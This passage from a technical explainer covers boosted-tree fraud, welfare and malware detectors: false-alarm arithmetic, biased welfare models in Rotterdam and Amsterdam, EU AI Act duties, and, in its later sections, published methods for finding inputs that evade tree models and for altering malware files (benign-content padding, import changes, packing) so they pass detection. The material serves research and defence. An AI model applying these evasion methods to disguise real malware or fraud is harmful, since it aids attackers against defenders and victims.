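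PwC describes outdated software and unheeded alerts rather than a model that misclassified a file. HHS, the US health department, concluded that the HSE had relied too much on antivirus software and had serious gaps in 25 of the 28 controls that work best against this kind of attack. A better detector might have stopped the attack on the first day, but acting on the alerts could also have stopped it weeks later. On May 13, one hospital and Ireland's Department of Health prevented an attack on their own networks.

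A later ransomware attack in London contributed to a patient's death. On June 3, 2024, it hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for the National Health Service. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists several hospital trusts and primary care in six London boroughs among the affected services. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

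The trust's statement covers the patient's care but not how the attackers got in. It is good evidence that ransomware can contribute to a death, but not that a detection model failed, let alone a boosted-tree model. In a hospital, where a security failure can endanger patients, malware detection is best seen as one layer of protection. Malware on a home computer usually leads to the loss of files or money.

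### Why most alerts can be false

False alarms can outnumber correct alerts in malware detection, as in the earlier payment example. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious and the detector matches the EMBER2024 model's true positive rate of 94.48% and false positive rate of 1%. In a million files, it would catch about 945 of the 1,000 malicious ones and miss about 55. It would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless files, so only 8.6% of its 10,935 alerts would be correct.

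In general, if π is the share of files that are malicious, the share of alerts that are correct is

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When π is very small, precision depends mainly on how FPR compares with π. For nine alerts in ten to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or 105 false alarms in a million files, with no loss of detection.

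In practice, a stricter alert threshold also lets more malware through. Suppose cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% lowered the true positive rate to 85%, an invented figure. False alarms would fall from 9,990 to 999, but missed malware would rise from 55 files to 150.

Even at the 0.2% false positive rate that Elastic reports, a million files would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and only a third of all alerts would be correct. Lists of known good files remove false alarms without raising the threshold.

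Antivirus vendors have to keep false alarms rare because one mistake can repeat on every computer that holds the same file. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows XP file, svchost.exe, for malware. Computers that quarantined the file lost their network connections or restarted over and over. The error came from a signature rather than a machine-learning model, but a model's false alarm on a common file could spread in the same way.

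The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let M be the cost of missing a bad case, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that this case is bad. Flagging the case saves pM on average and costs (1 − p)F, so it is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a fraudulent payment costs 240 and blocking a genuine one costs 10, the firm should block any payment with a fraud probability above 4%. Of the payments right at that threshold, 24 in every 25 would be genuine. A threshold of 50% is right only when the two errors cost the same. The calculation works only if the model's scores are true probabilities, so a firm that gave fraud extra weight in training has to correct its scores first.

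The operator normally sets F. A bank may count the lost fee and the risk of losing the customer, but it has little reason to count the customer's wasted time. This matters more in welfare, where the person under suspicion can't switch to another provider.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city later gave the model file and source code to investigative journalists, who described their work in Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). It also accidentally gave them the training data, in the code behind some charts.

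The version the journalists examined was a gradient boosting machine with 500 trees, each with up to nine tests. It used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. Officials ranked recipients by score and referred the top 10% for investigation, an average of about 1,000 people a year. Because the threshold was a rank and not a fixed probability, officials would have referred people even if nobody had been cheating.

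Investigators could check bank statements or make home visits, during which they reportedly counted toothbrushes. For some people, small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of benefits. The training data labelled both accidental rule-breaking and deliberate cheating as "fraud".

The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random, according to Lighthouse Reports. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. If the 50% improvement applies to that figure, about 32 of every 100 people flagged had broken a rule and 68 had not. The model would then have found about 105 more cases per 1,000 investigations than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh given these figures, but the gain was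 small for a system that put so many people under suspicion.

To measure the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They marked everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, left all other inputs unchanged, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the high-risk threshold. Using the same method, the journalists found that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin.

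Age had the largest effect, with younger people scoring higher. But the trees were trained on data that included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

The training data could also mislead the model because only some cases came from random checks. Others came from anonymous tips and from campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips are more likely than campaigns to uncover fraud, and women are more often the subject of tips, the model will learn to associate women with fraud even if men and women cheat equally often.

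The journalists did not have the outcomes of individual investigations, so they could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. Changing one input at a time can also create unlikely profiles, such as a 60-year-old with a small child. The experiment does show that gender and language affected the scores directly, and not only through correlated inputs.

Rotterdam's code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city changed the model's inputs four times, and suspended the system in 2021 after internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

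### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with a simpler model that screened new welfare applications. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of boosted-tree model in which each tree normally uses only one feature. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve, so the score is

score(x) = base score + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where x₁ to x₁₅ are the model's 15 features. Anyone can plot the 15 curves and see exactly how each feature moves the score, which is impossible with 500 trees that mix 315 inputs. (Models of this type can also include terms for pairs of features.) None of Amsterdam's features was gender or ethnic background, although the designers knew that some could act as proxies for them.

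The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
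| Flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that it was unfair to Dutch ones. Both can be true because the two groups differed in how many applications deserved investigation. Working back from the table, the share was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, at least as the city's staff judged them. If p is that share and FDR is the proportion of flags that are wrong, then

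FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR)

When p differs between two groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot have the same FPR, TPR and FDR for both, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the second row of the table) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To reduce the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, the city changed the weights of the training cases. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite for applications that did not deserve investigation. In a repeat of the test, the gap nearly disappeared. But the gap in the proportion of flags that were wrong grew, as did the difference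 in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

From June to August 2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. Applicants with Dutch nationality were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them. The applications it flagged were barely more likely to deserve investigation than those flagged by caseworkers. In late November the city announced it would shelve the project.

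A mismatch in base rates probably explains many of the extra investigations. More than half the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% is close to the true share, and nothing else differed between the training data and real life, a score at the city's threshold of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. A higher threshold could have fixed this problem, but not necessarily the new bias, which nobody has fully explained.

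Amsterdam's model was easier to understand than Rotterdam's, and the city tested it much more carefully, but it still didn't work in the pilot. The old process was also biased, since caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't treat fraud detection as a single category. It places special duties on "high-risk" systems, which are those that could threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, use suitable training data and allow for human oversight.

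The EU AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud detector is usually not high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A system that meets this condition remains exempt even if a lender later uses its output to judge creditworthiness. Someone refused a loan because of a fraud score could therefore have less protection under the Act than someone refused because of a credit score.

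The draft guidelines treat welfare differently. They count a system as high-risk if it flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even when a caseworker then takes over, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Amsterdam's model closely matches this description. Rotterdam's model scored people already receiving benefits, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page says the high-risk category includes decisions to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

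Malware detectors are generally not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act covers safety components in certain critical infrastructure, including electricity, water and road traffic, but the draft guidelines exclude tools used only for cybersecurity. Hospitals aren't on the infrastructure list, so the law gives a hospital's malware detector no special status as a safety system, despite the cyberattacks that disrupted hospitals in Ireland and London.

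The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses discussed here. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

The same amendment lets organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for and correct bias when other data is not enough, subject to strict safeguards. This also applies to systems that are not high-risk, so a bank could use such data to check whether its fraud detector wrongly blocks some groups more than others, though the amendment does not require it to check.

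## How can an attacker find an input that the trees misjudge?

An attacker who knows how a boosted-tree model calculates its scores can search for the smallest change to a payment or file that brings the score below the alert threshold. This search takes place in feature space, which means it changes the numbers that the model takes as input. Producing a real file or payment with those numbers is a separate problem.

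In many published tests, tiny changes to an input were enough to fool the trees. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), however, an exact search found almost no way past tree models that detect attacks in network traffic. The difference probably comes more from the data and the rules of each test than from the trees.

### Boxes with a constant score

The split points on the way to a leaf mark out a box in feature space, meaning a range of values for each feature. Boxes from different trees overlap to form smaller boxes, and the model's total score is constant inside each one. The three-tree payment model from earlier has one split point per feature, which gives eight boxes.

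| Amount | Account age | Payments in the last hour | Score | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 200 | Under 30 days | More than 3 | 1.8 | 0.858 |
| 200 or less | Under 30 days | More than 3 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Above 200 | 30 days or more | More than 3 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Above 200 | Under 30 days | 3 or fewer | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| 200 or less | 30 days or more | More than 3 | −1.2 | 0.231 |
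| 200 or less | Under 30 days | 3 or fewer | −1.3 | 0.214 |
| Above 200 | 30 days or more | 3 or fewer | −1.3 | 0.214 |
| 200 or less | 30 days or more | 3 or fewer | −2.8 | 0.057 |

The payment of 240, from a 10-day-old account with 5 payments in the last hour, falls in the top row. The alert threshold is a probability of 0.5, so the payment needs a score below 0 to pass. Lowering the amount to 200 gives a score of 0.3, and slowing to 3 payments an hour gives 0.2, so the operator would still block the payment after either change alone. Making both changes brings the score to −1.3, a probability of 0.214, and the payment passes. Waiting until the account is 30 days old would take 20 days and would not be enough on its own.

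The alert threshold affects how many changes the attacker needs. At a threshold of 0.1, only the bottom row passes, so the attacker would need all three.

Real models have far too many boxes to list. Fifteen features with 20 split points each would give 21¹⁵ boxes, or about 7 × 10¹⁹.

### Distance and cost

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, set out the search as an optimisation problem. Given an input x that the model flags, find the x′ that solves

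minimise d(x, x′) subject to score(x′) < alert threshold

where d is a measure of distance. They used four:

- **L0** is the number of features that change, however large the changes are.
- **L1** is the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- **L2** is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- **L∞** (L-infinity) is the size of the largest single change.

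The payment has three ways to pass with two changes each, and the measures disagree about them.

| Changes | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount to 200, payments to 3 | 2 | 42 | 40.0 | 40 |
| Account age to 30 days, payments to 3 | 2 | 22 | 20.1 | 20 |
| Amount to 200, account age to 30 days | 2 | 60 | 44.7 | 40 |

All three changes are equal under L0. The other measures rank ageing the account as the smallest change, because 20 days is a smaller number than 40 units of money. But a fraudster in a hurry would rather lower the amount, which takes seconds, than wait 20 days.

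Adding days to money makes little sense, so researchers usually rescale the features first, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation. This puts the features on a common scale but doesn't make distance match the difficulty of changing them. If account ages vary by hundreds of days, 20 days becomes a tiny distance, although the fraudster still has to wait 20 days. Kantchelian and colleagues' method can give each feature its own weight under L0, but someone has to know how hard each feature is to change. Most published distances measure how fragile a model is and give little indication of how much time or money an attacker would need to evade it.

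### An exact search

Kantchelian and colleagues turned the search into a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can find the best solution to such a program and prove that no better one exists.

For the payment model, let a be 1 if the attacker lowers the amount to 200 and 0 otherwise. Let o be 1 if the attacker ages the account to 30 days, and s be 1 if the attacker slows to 3 payments an hour. The payment passes if

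1.8 − 1.5a − 1.5o − 1.6s < 0

For the L0 distance, the solver minimises a + o + s. For L1, it minimises 40a + 20o + 2s. The L1 solution is o = s = 1, at a distance of 22.

Larger models need more variables and constraints, of four kinds:

- **Tests.** Each distinct test gets a variable that is 1 when the test is true. Constraints keep these consistent when several tests use the same feature. An amount below 200 is also below 500, for instance, so the variable for "below 200" can't exceed the one for "below 500".
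- **Leaves.** Each leaf gets a variable, and the variables in one tree must add up to 1. A leaf's variable can be 1 only if every test on the path to that leaf has the right answer.
- **Score.** The total score is the base score plus each leaf's number times its variable, and it must fall on the other side of the alert threshold.
- **Distance.** Only the box matters to the model, so the cheapest new value for a feature is always just across the nearest edge of the chosen box. The solver can therefore calculate L0, L1 and squared L2 as weighted sums of the test variables. L∞ needs one extra variable, which must be at least as large as every feature's change.

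The program can also include rules about which inputs are possible. If a model represents the customer's country as a set of yes-or-no columns, one constraint ensures that exactly one of them is "yes".

The program grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but solving it can take a very long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding any input with a positive score, however far it is from the original input, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem quickly.

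The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a list of m clauses, such as "A or not B or C", the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. The proof uses one tree per clause, which adds 1 to the score if the clause is true and subtracts m if it is false. If every clause is true, the score is m, but a single false clause brings it down to at most (m − 1) − m = −1. Anyone who could quickly find an input with a positive score whenever one exists could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

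This result concerns the worst case, and some models are easy to search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (2020) that a single tree is easy to search under all four distances. The attacker measures the distance from the input to each leaf's box and picks the closest box with the desired verdict. For each feature, the distance is zero if the input's value lies in the box's range, and otherwise the gap to the nearest edge.

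The smallest change that gets past the model is easy to find under L0 and L∞ when every tree is a stump, meaning a tree with a single test. The payment model consists entirely of stumps, so changing one feature lowers the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. That amount is 1.6 for the payment rate and 1.5 each for the amount and the account's age. To find the L0 distance, which is the number of features that must change, the attacker adds up the largest reductions until they exceed 1.8. Here the attacker needs two features. This method would also work on Amsterdam's welfare model if each of its trees used only one feature.

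Under L1 and L2, the problem is NP-complete even when the trees are stumps. The features share one budget, so the attacker has to find a combination of changes that stays within that budget and lowers the score enough. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit.

### Trees and handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten 2s and 6s, each with 784 pixels. They chose digits partly because each pixel can change independently of the others. They trained seven kinds of model to tell the two digits apart. These included an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees, a random forest and a neural network. They then took 100 test images that all seven models had classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it.

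The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest models to fool under all four distance measures, even though they were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%. Under L1 and L2, negligible changes to the input were enough to fool them.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the trees. The solver found the smallest change that would fool them, but the neural network and one other model were tested only with approximate attacks, which can miss smaller changes. Still, a model built from 60 linear classifiers also went through the exact search and was about as robust as the neural network, so the stronger attack doesn't fully explain why the trees came last. The result also comes from images of just two digits, and an attacker can change pixels much more freely than the features of a payment.

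### Faster searches

Exact search is too slow for some large models, so Kantchelian and colleagues also developed a faster method for L0. It changes the single feature that helps most, then repeats until the model's classification changes. In the earlier example, it would first slow the payments, leaving a score of 0.2, and then lower the amount or make the account older.

To find the best single change, a simple program would rescore the input for every split point in the model. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this with a technique called symbolic prediction. The program walks down each tree and follows every branch that the input could reach with at most one changed feature. It records which feature would have to change, the range of values that would work, and the leaf's number. Adding up these records across the trees shows which change moves the score most. The program visits each node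 at most once per round. (The researchers also used this method to create training examples for a more robust model, a defence discussed later.)

The weakness of this approach is that some leaves can be reached only by changing two or more features together. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) address this in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* by searching through leaves instead of features. They represent an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. All inputs with the same leaf tuple lie in the same box and get the same score.

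The search starts from an input that already passes and works back towards the original. At each step, it considers leaf tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree, discards any that are impossible or that the model would flag, and moves to the one closest to the original. It considers only trees whose split points keep the current input away from the original, because changes in the other trees can't help.

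On the payment model, the search could start in the bottom row of the table of boxes, where all three features are changed and the L1 distance is 62. Restoring the amount to 240 cuts the distance to 22, and the payment still passes. Restoring either of the other features would get the payment blocked, so the search stops. In this case 22 is the exact minimum, but on larger models the search is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

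Zhang and colleagues compared their search with the exact method and several black-box attacks. One of these, HopSkipJump, uses only the model's decision and moves along the boundary between "flag" and "pass". The table gives the average L∞ distance and the time per input for ordinary boosted trees, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Exact distance | Exact time | Leaf-tuple distance | Leaf-tuple time | HopSkipJump distance |
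|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.013 s | 0.235 | 0.001 s | 0.256 |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 27.5 s | 0.001 | 0.051 s | 0.023 |
| Ten handwritten digits | 0.014 | 375 s | 0.029 | 0.237 s | 0.117 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.004 | 0.036 s | 0.012 |

The web-spam result is the most relevant to security. On average, changing each feature by less than a thousandth of its range was enough to make the model misjudge an input. The breast-cancer model needed changes more than 200 times as large, so how easily a model can be fooled varies greatly between datasets.

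HopSkipJump did worse because the boundary of a tree model has many corners. An attack that follows the boundary may first have to move away from the original input to reach a closer box, and HopSkipJump doesn't do this. The leaf-tuple search can move directly to the closer box, but it needs full knowledge of the trees. An outsider would have to run it on a surrogate model, and the resulting input might not fool the target model.

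An attacker with many inputs to disguise can also use earlier evasions to find new ones. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scammers registering large numbers of web domains. In its experiments, which generated 10,000 evasions on each of two datasets, digits and web spam, most evasions changed the same few features. Fewer than 10% of features were changed in more than 5% of the evasions.

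Their method runs up to 500 initial searches to identify the features that change most often, then holds the rest fixed. On average, it left 17% of the features free to change. Fixing the others lets the method remove every branch that the input can no longer reach, so the trees it searches are smaller. Across ten datasets, the shortened search was nine times as fast as the full search and found 90% of the evasions that existed. A version that ran the full search whenever the shortened one failed found all of them and was four times as fast as the full search alone.

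Defenders can use the same shortcut to test their own models. It also gives them a short list of features to watch.

### Attacks that need a slope

*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for detecting network intrusions, includes XGBoost and LightGBM among its models partly because trees give attackers no slope, or gradient, to follow. But the exact and leaf-tuple searches don't need a gradient.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows how misleading a gradient-based test can be. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked an XGBoost model that recognises phishing pages with 98.1% accuracy. One attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and checking whether the score changes. The score stays the same inside a box, so ZOO chooses directions more or less at random.

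A second method, Square Attack, makes random changes to groups of features and keeps those that help. Rajhans and Khawarev averaged the model's accuracy over a range of limits on how far each feature could change, from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. The average was 98.0% under ZOO, 65.3% under HopSkipJump and 36.2% under Square Attack. ZOO made 980 queries per input at each limit, compared with 150 for Square Attack, and giving ZOO ten times as many rounds did not help.

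Testing with ZOO alone would have made the model look almost impossible to fool. The pattern was similar on three network traffic datasets, although all the figures come from single runs on at most 300 inputs.

An attacker can also use the gradients of a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the trees. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used a neural network's gradients to alter records of traffic from internet-connected devices, then gave the altered records to a random forest. Changes of only 0.01 standard deviations cut the forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%. The neural network's accuracy was still 95.5%.

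Raj and colleagues blame the sharp split points of trees. Their choice of features may matter as much, because the model's inputs included each connection's identifier and timestamp. If the researchers who recorded the traffic ran each attack at a particular time, a forest could learn to identify attacks by their timestamps, and a small shift in the timestamp would then change its classification.

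### Why some network detectors held up

Zaro trained XGBoost, a random forest and two neural networks on records of network connections, called flows. Each flow has 82 features, such as the number, size and timing of its packets. Zaro set every model's alert threshold for a 1% false positive rate, then tried to make known attacks look harmless.

The main tests allowed each feature to change by up to 0.2 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, which is enough to nearly double a typical feature. Zaro ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search on about 1,000 attack flows in each of five runs. The search proved that no change within the limit would evade the random forest for 99.8% of flows, or XGBoost for 100.0% after rounding. Raising the limit to 0.5 standard deviations, which lets a typical feature grow to about five times its original value, lowered these figures only to 98.8% and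 99.3%.

One of the neural networks detected just 18.7% of attacks at the higher limit, so the trees were now the most robust models and not the least. Because the search was exact, a weak attack can't explain the trees' success. Several differences in the set-up might:

- **Fixed features.** Zaro let the attacker change only 42 of the 82 features, leaving out those that depend on the victim's replies or on how the network protocol works. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits may use the fixed features but did not check this. In the payment example, an attacker who could not change the payment rate or the account's age would have no way to pass.
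- **Alert threshold.** The models separated the training attacks from harmless traffic almost perfectly, so a 1% false positive rate may have put the threshold far below a probability of 0.5. An attack would then have to lower its score much further to pass.
- **Scale of the changes.** Rajhans and Khawarev did not use a logarithmic scale. Suppose a typical flow carries 3,000 bytes, but a few huge downloads push the standard deviation up to 1 million. Their limit of 0.3 standard deviations would then allow an extra 300,000 bytes, about 100 times the flow's original size.
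- **Possible values.** Zaro rounded whole-number features and kept each minimum below its average. Rajhans and Khawarev had no such rules, and describe their phishing features as taking two or three values each. A change of 0.3 standard deviations can't turn one of those values into another, so it creates numbers that no real page would produce.
- **What counts as success.** Zaro counted only attacks that passed as harmless. Rajhans and Khawarev's accuracy figures also fall when a harmless case becomes a false alarm.

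Easy data alone probably doesn't explain the protection. Two of Rajhans and Khawarev's traffic datasets were also almost perfectly separable, but XGBoost's average accuracy on them still fell below 50% under Square Attack. Running Zaro's exact search with all 82 features free to change would show how much of the protection comes from holding some of them fixed.

Despite this result, attacks of a kind the detectors had not trained on could often get past them. Zaro also retrained the detectors with one family of attacks left out each time, then tested them on that family. On average, XGBoost detected 40.2% of these unfamiliar attacks and the random forest detected 76.2%. When port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open services, were left out of training, XGBoost caught only about 10% of them. An attacker might therefore do better with a new kind of attack than by adjusting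 a familiar one.

### Glitches

Tree models can give odd outputs between split points even without an attacker. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as a sudden reversal in the output as one feature rises and the others stay the same. In the paper's example, a college rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

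The three-tree payment model can't have a glitch because each feature has only one split point. Suppose a fourth tree adds −0.4 for amounts above 190 and +0.4 for the rest. For a 10-day-old account with 5 recent payments, the scores are now:

| Amount | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | 0.7 | Block |
| 195 | −0.1 | Pass |
| 205 | 1.4 | Block |

A fraudster could now get through by changing only the amount, to a value between 190 and 200. An attack based on the assumption that smaller payments always look safer could easily miss this range, while an exact search would find it.

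Chandra and colleagues measure a glitch by dividing the smaller of its two jumps by its width. If x⁻ and x⁺ are the values on either side of x, and f is the model's output, then

magnitude = min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

In the payment example, the smaller jump is 0.8 and the gap is about 10 wide, so the magnitude is about 0.08. A model whose output can only rise as a feature increases has no glitches in that feature, which is one argument for the monotone constraints discussed later.

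Deciding whether a model has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even when no path in a tree has more than four tests. Chandra and colleagues adapted Kantchelian and colleagues' program to search for glitches and found them in almost every model they examined. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again as a measure of cell deformity increased. Three cancer specialists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

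These searches covered the whole feature space, including combinations of values that may never occur in practice. When the researchers looked only near real test cases, they found between 1 and 72 glitches in each of seven models, out of ten tested. They suspect that most glitches come from regions with little training data, but have not tested this.

A related approach measures how much of a model's feature space is fragile. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of boxes in that space from which changing a few chosen features can shift the score by more than a set amount. They had fairness in mind, with race or gender as the chosen features, but a fraud or malware team could choose the features that an attacker controls. The count was lower for models trained with regularisation, the family of penalties that includes XGBoost's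 λ.

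## Can malware be changed to pass and still work?

Malware authors can often alter a file so that a tree model classifies it as harmless and the malware still works. The most effective published attacks on the tree model released with the first EMBER dataset succeeded with about three quarters of the files or more. But the highest success rates come from a study that didn't run the altered files, and a newer EMBER model was harder to evade.

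### From a list of numbers back to a file

The searches described so far produce a list of numbers that would pass. A malware author needs a file that has those numbers, loads in Windows and still does its job. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe how this gap between feature space (the numbers) and problem space (the files) limits an attacker in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

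The feature-extraction software, φ (phi), turns a file z into a list of features x = φ(z). Computing x from z is easy, but there is no general way to recover z from x. EMBER's features record how often each byte value occurs but not the order of the bytes, so a vast number of files share the same counts, and nearly all of them would fail to run. Some feature lists match no file at all, such as one with a file size of zero and 40 sections.

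A real attack has to meet four conditions:

- **Available changes.** The attacker needs changes that software can make automatically. Adding something is usually safer than removing it, because the program may depend on what is already there.
- **Preserved function.** The altered program must still do what the original did. No method can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so researchers run both and compare.
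- **Plausibility.** The file should look ordinary to a human analyst.
- **Resistance to clean-up.** The defender may strip out irrelevant content before extracting the features. One attack on Android malware only added entries to the list in which an app declares its components and permissions, and a defender can find and discard permissions that the app never uses.

These conditions have side effects. Suppose a search in feature space finds that the change δ (delta) would be enough. The attacker edits the file, an operation written T, and gets

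φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η (eta) covers every feature that moved only because the file had to keep working. For example, code that calls one extra function may need further data and other functions to go with it. These side effects can raise the score or lower it, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. Attack software therefore tends to change the real file, submit it and see what happens.

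Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack exists only if an attack in feature space exists. So if an exact search like Kantchelian and colleagues' finds no evasion within certain limits, no real file within those limits can evade the model either. But the limits are usually small distances in feature space, and malware authors have little reason to stay within them. Adding a megabyte to a program takes almost no effort and can change many features by a large amount.

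Finding feature values that evade the classifier guarantees a working file only if the attacker can set every relevant feature at will. Attackers can do this with the pixels of an image, but seldom with the features of a program.

Attackers can still meet the four conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues copied working pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones and produced thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes on average for each. These got past a well-known detector and a hardened version of it. Both detectors were linear models, so the experiment doesn't show how well decision trees would have done.

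### Added content, altered metadata and packing

Most published attacks on Windows detectors use one or more of three kinds of change. The simplest is to add content that the program never runs, often copied from harmless software. A single addition changes the file's size, byte counts, apparent randomness and text statistics. If the content goes into a new section, the number, names and sizes of the sections also change.

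The effect on the byte counts is easy to calculate. If a file has n bytes, of which a share p are zeros, and the attacker adds m bytes with a share q of zeros, then

new share = (n·p + m·q) / (n + m)

If an attacker adds 900 kilobytes of harmless content that is 30% zeros to a 300-kilobyte file that is 1% zeros, the share of zeros rises to 22.8%. The shares of all 256 byte values are averaged in the same way, so three quarters of the file's byte profile now comes from the harmless content. The attacker can't set the 256 shares separately or remove the malware's own bytes, but can dilute those bytes until many features cross their split points together.

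*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding random bytes to malware lowered detection only slightly, while adding content from harmless programs lowered it a great deal. One likely reason is that random bytes resemble compressed or encrypted code, which is common in malware.

The second approach is to alter metadata. A Windows file contains section names, a checksum, debugging information and a list of the system functions it imports, and much of this can change without affecting what the program does. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) tested only changes to imports. Adding 20 imports to each malware sample's feature list cut a detector's true positive rate from 87.5% to 30%. The detector combined several kinds of classifier and used only imports as features,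 so the same change would probably have less effect on a tree model that uses all of EMBER's features.

Packing is a more drastic change. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a small loader that restores the original when the file runs. This hides most of the original code, text and imports from static analysis, which finds the packer's own instead.

The evidence on whether packing helps an attacker is contradictory. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018), packing was the most common successful change in three of four groups of malware. Demetrio and colleagues used the same packer on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs. It raised the malware scores of the harmless programs and barely changed those of the malicious ones. Demetrio and colleagues suspect that the training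 data had plenty of packed malware and little packed harmless software, which would teach a model to treat packing as a sign of malware. Such a model will be harder to evade by packing, but it will also flag more harmless packed programs. The two studies attacked different versions of the model, so both results may be right.

### Eight years of tests on EMBER models

The main tests on real files used EMBER's public LightGBM model or a closely related model. They include the tests by Anderson and Demetrio, as well as those in *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026).

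| Test | Target | Malware files | Budget per file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Forerunner of the EMBER model | 200 in each of four groups | 10 changes | 10% to 24% passed |
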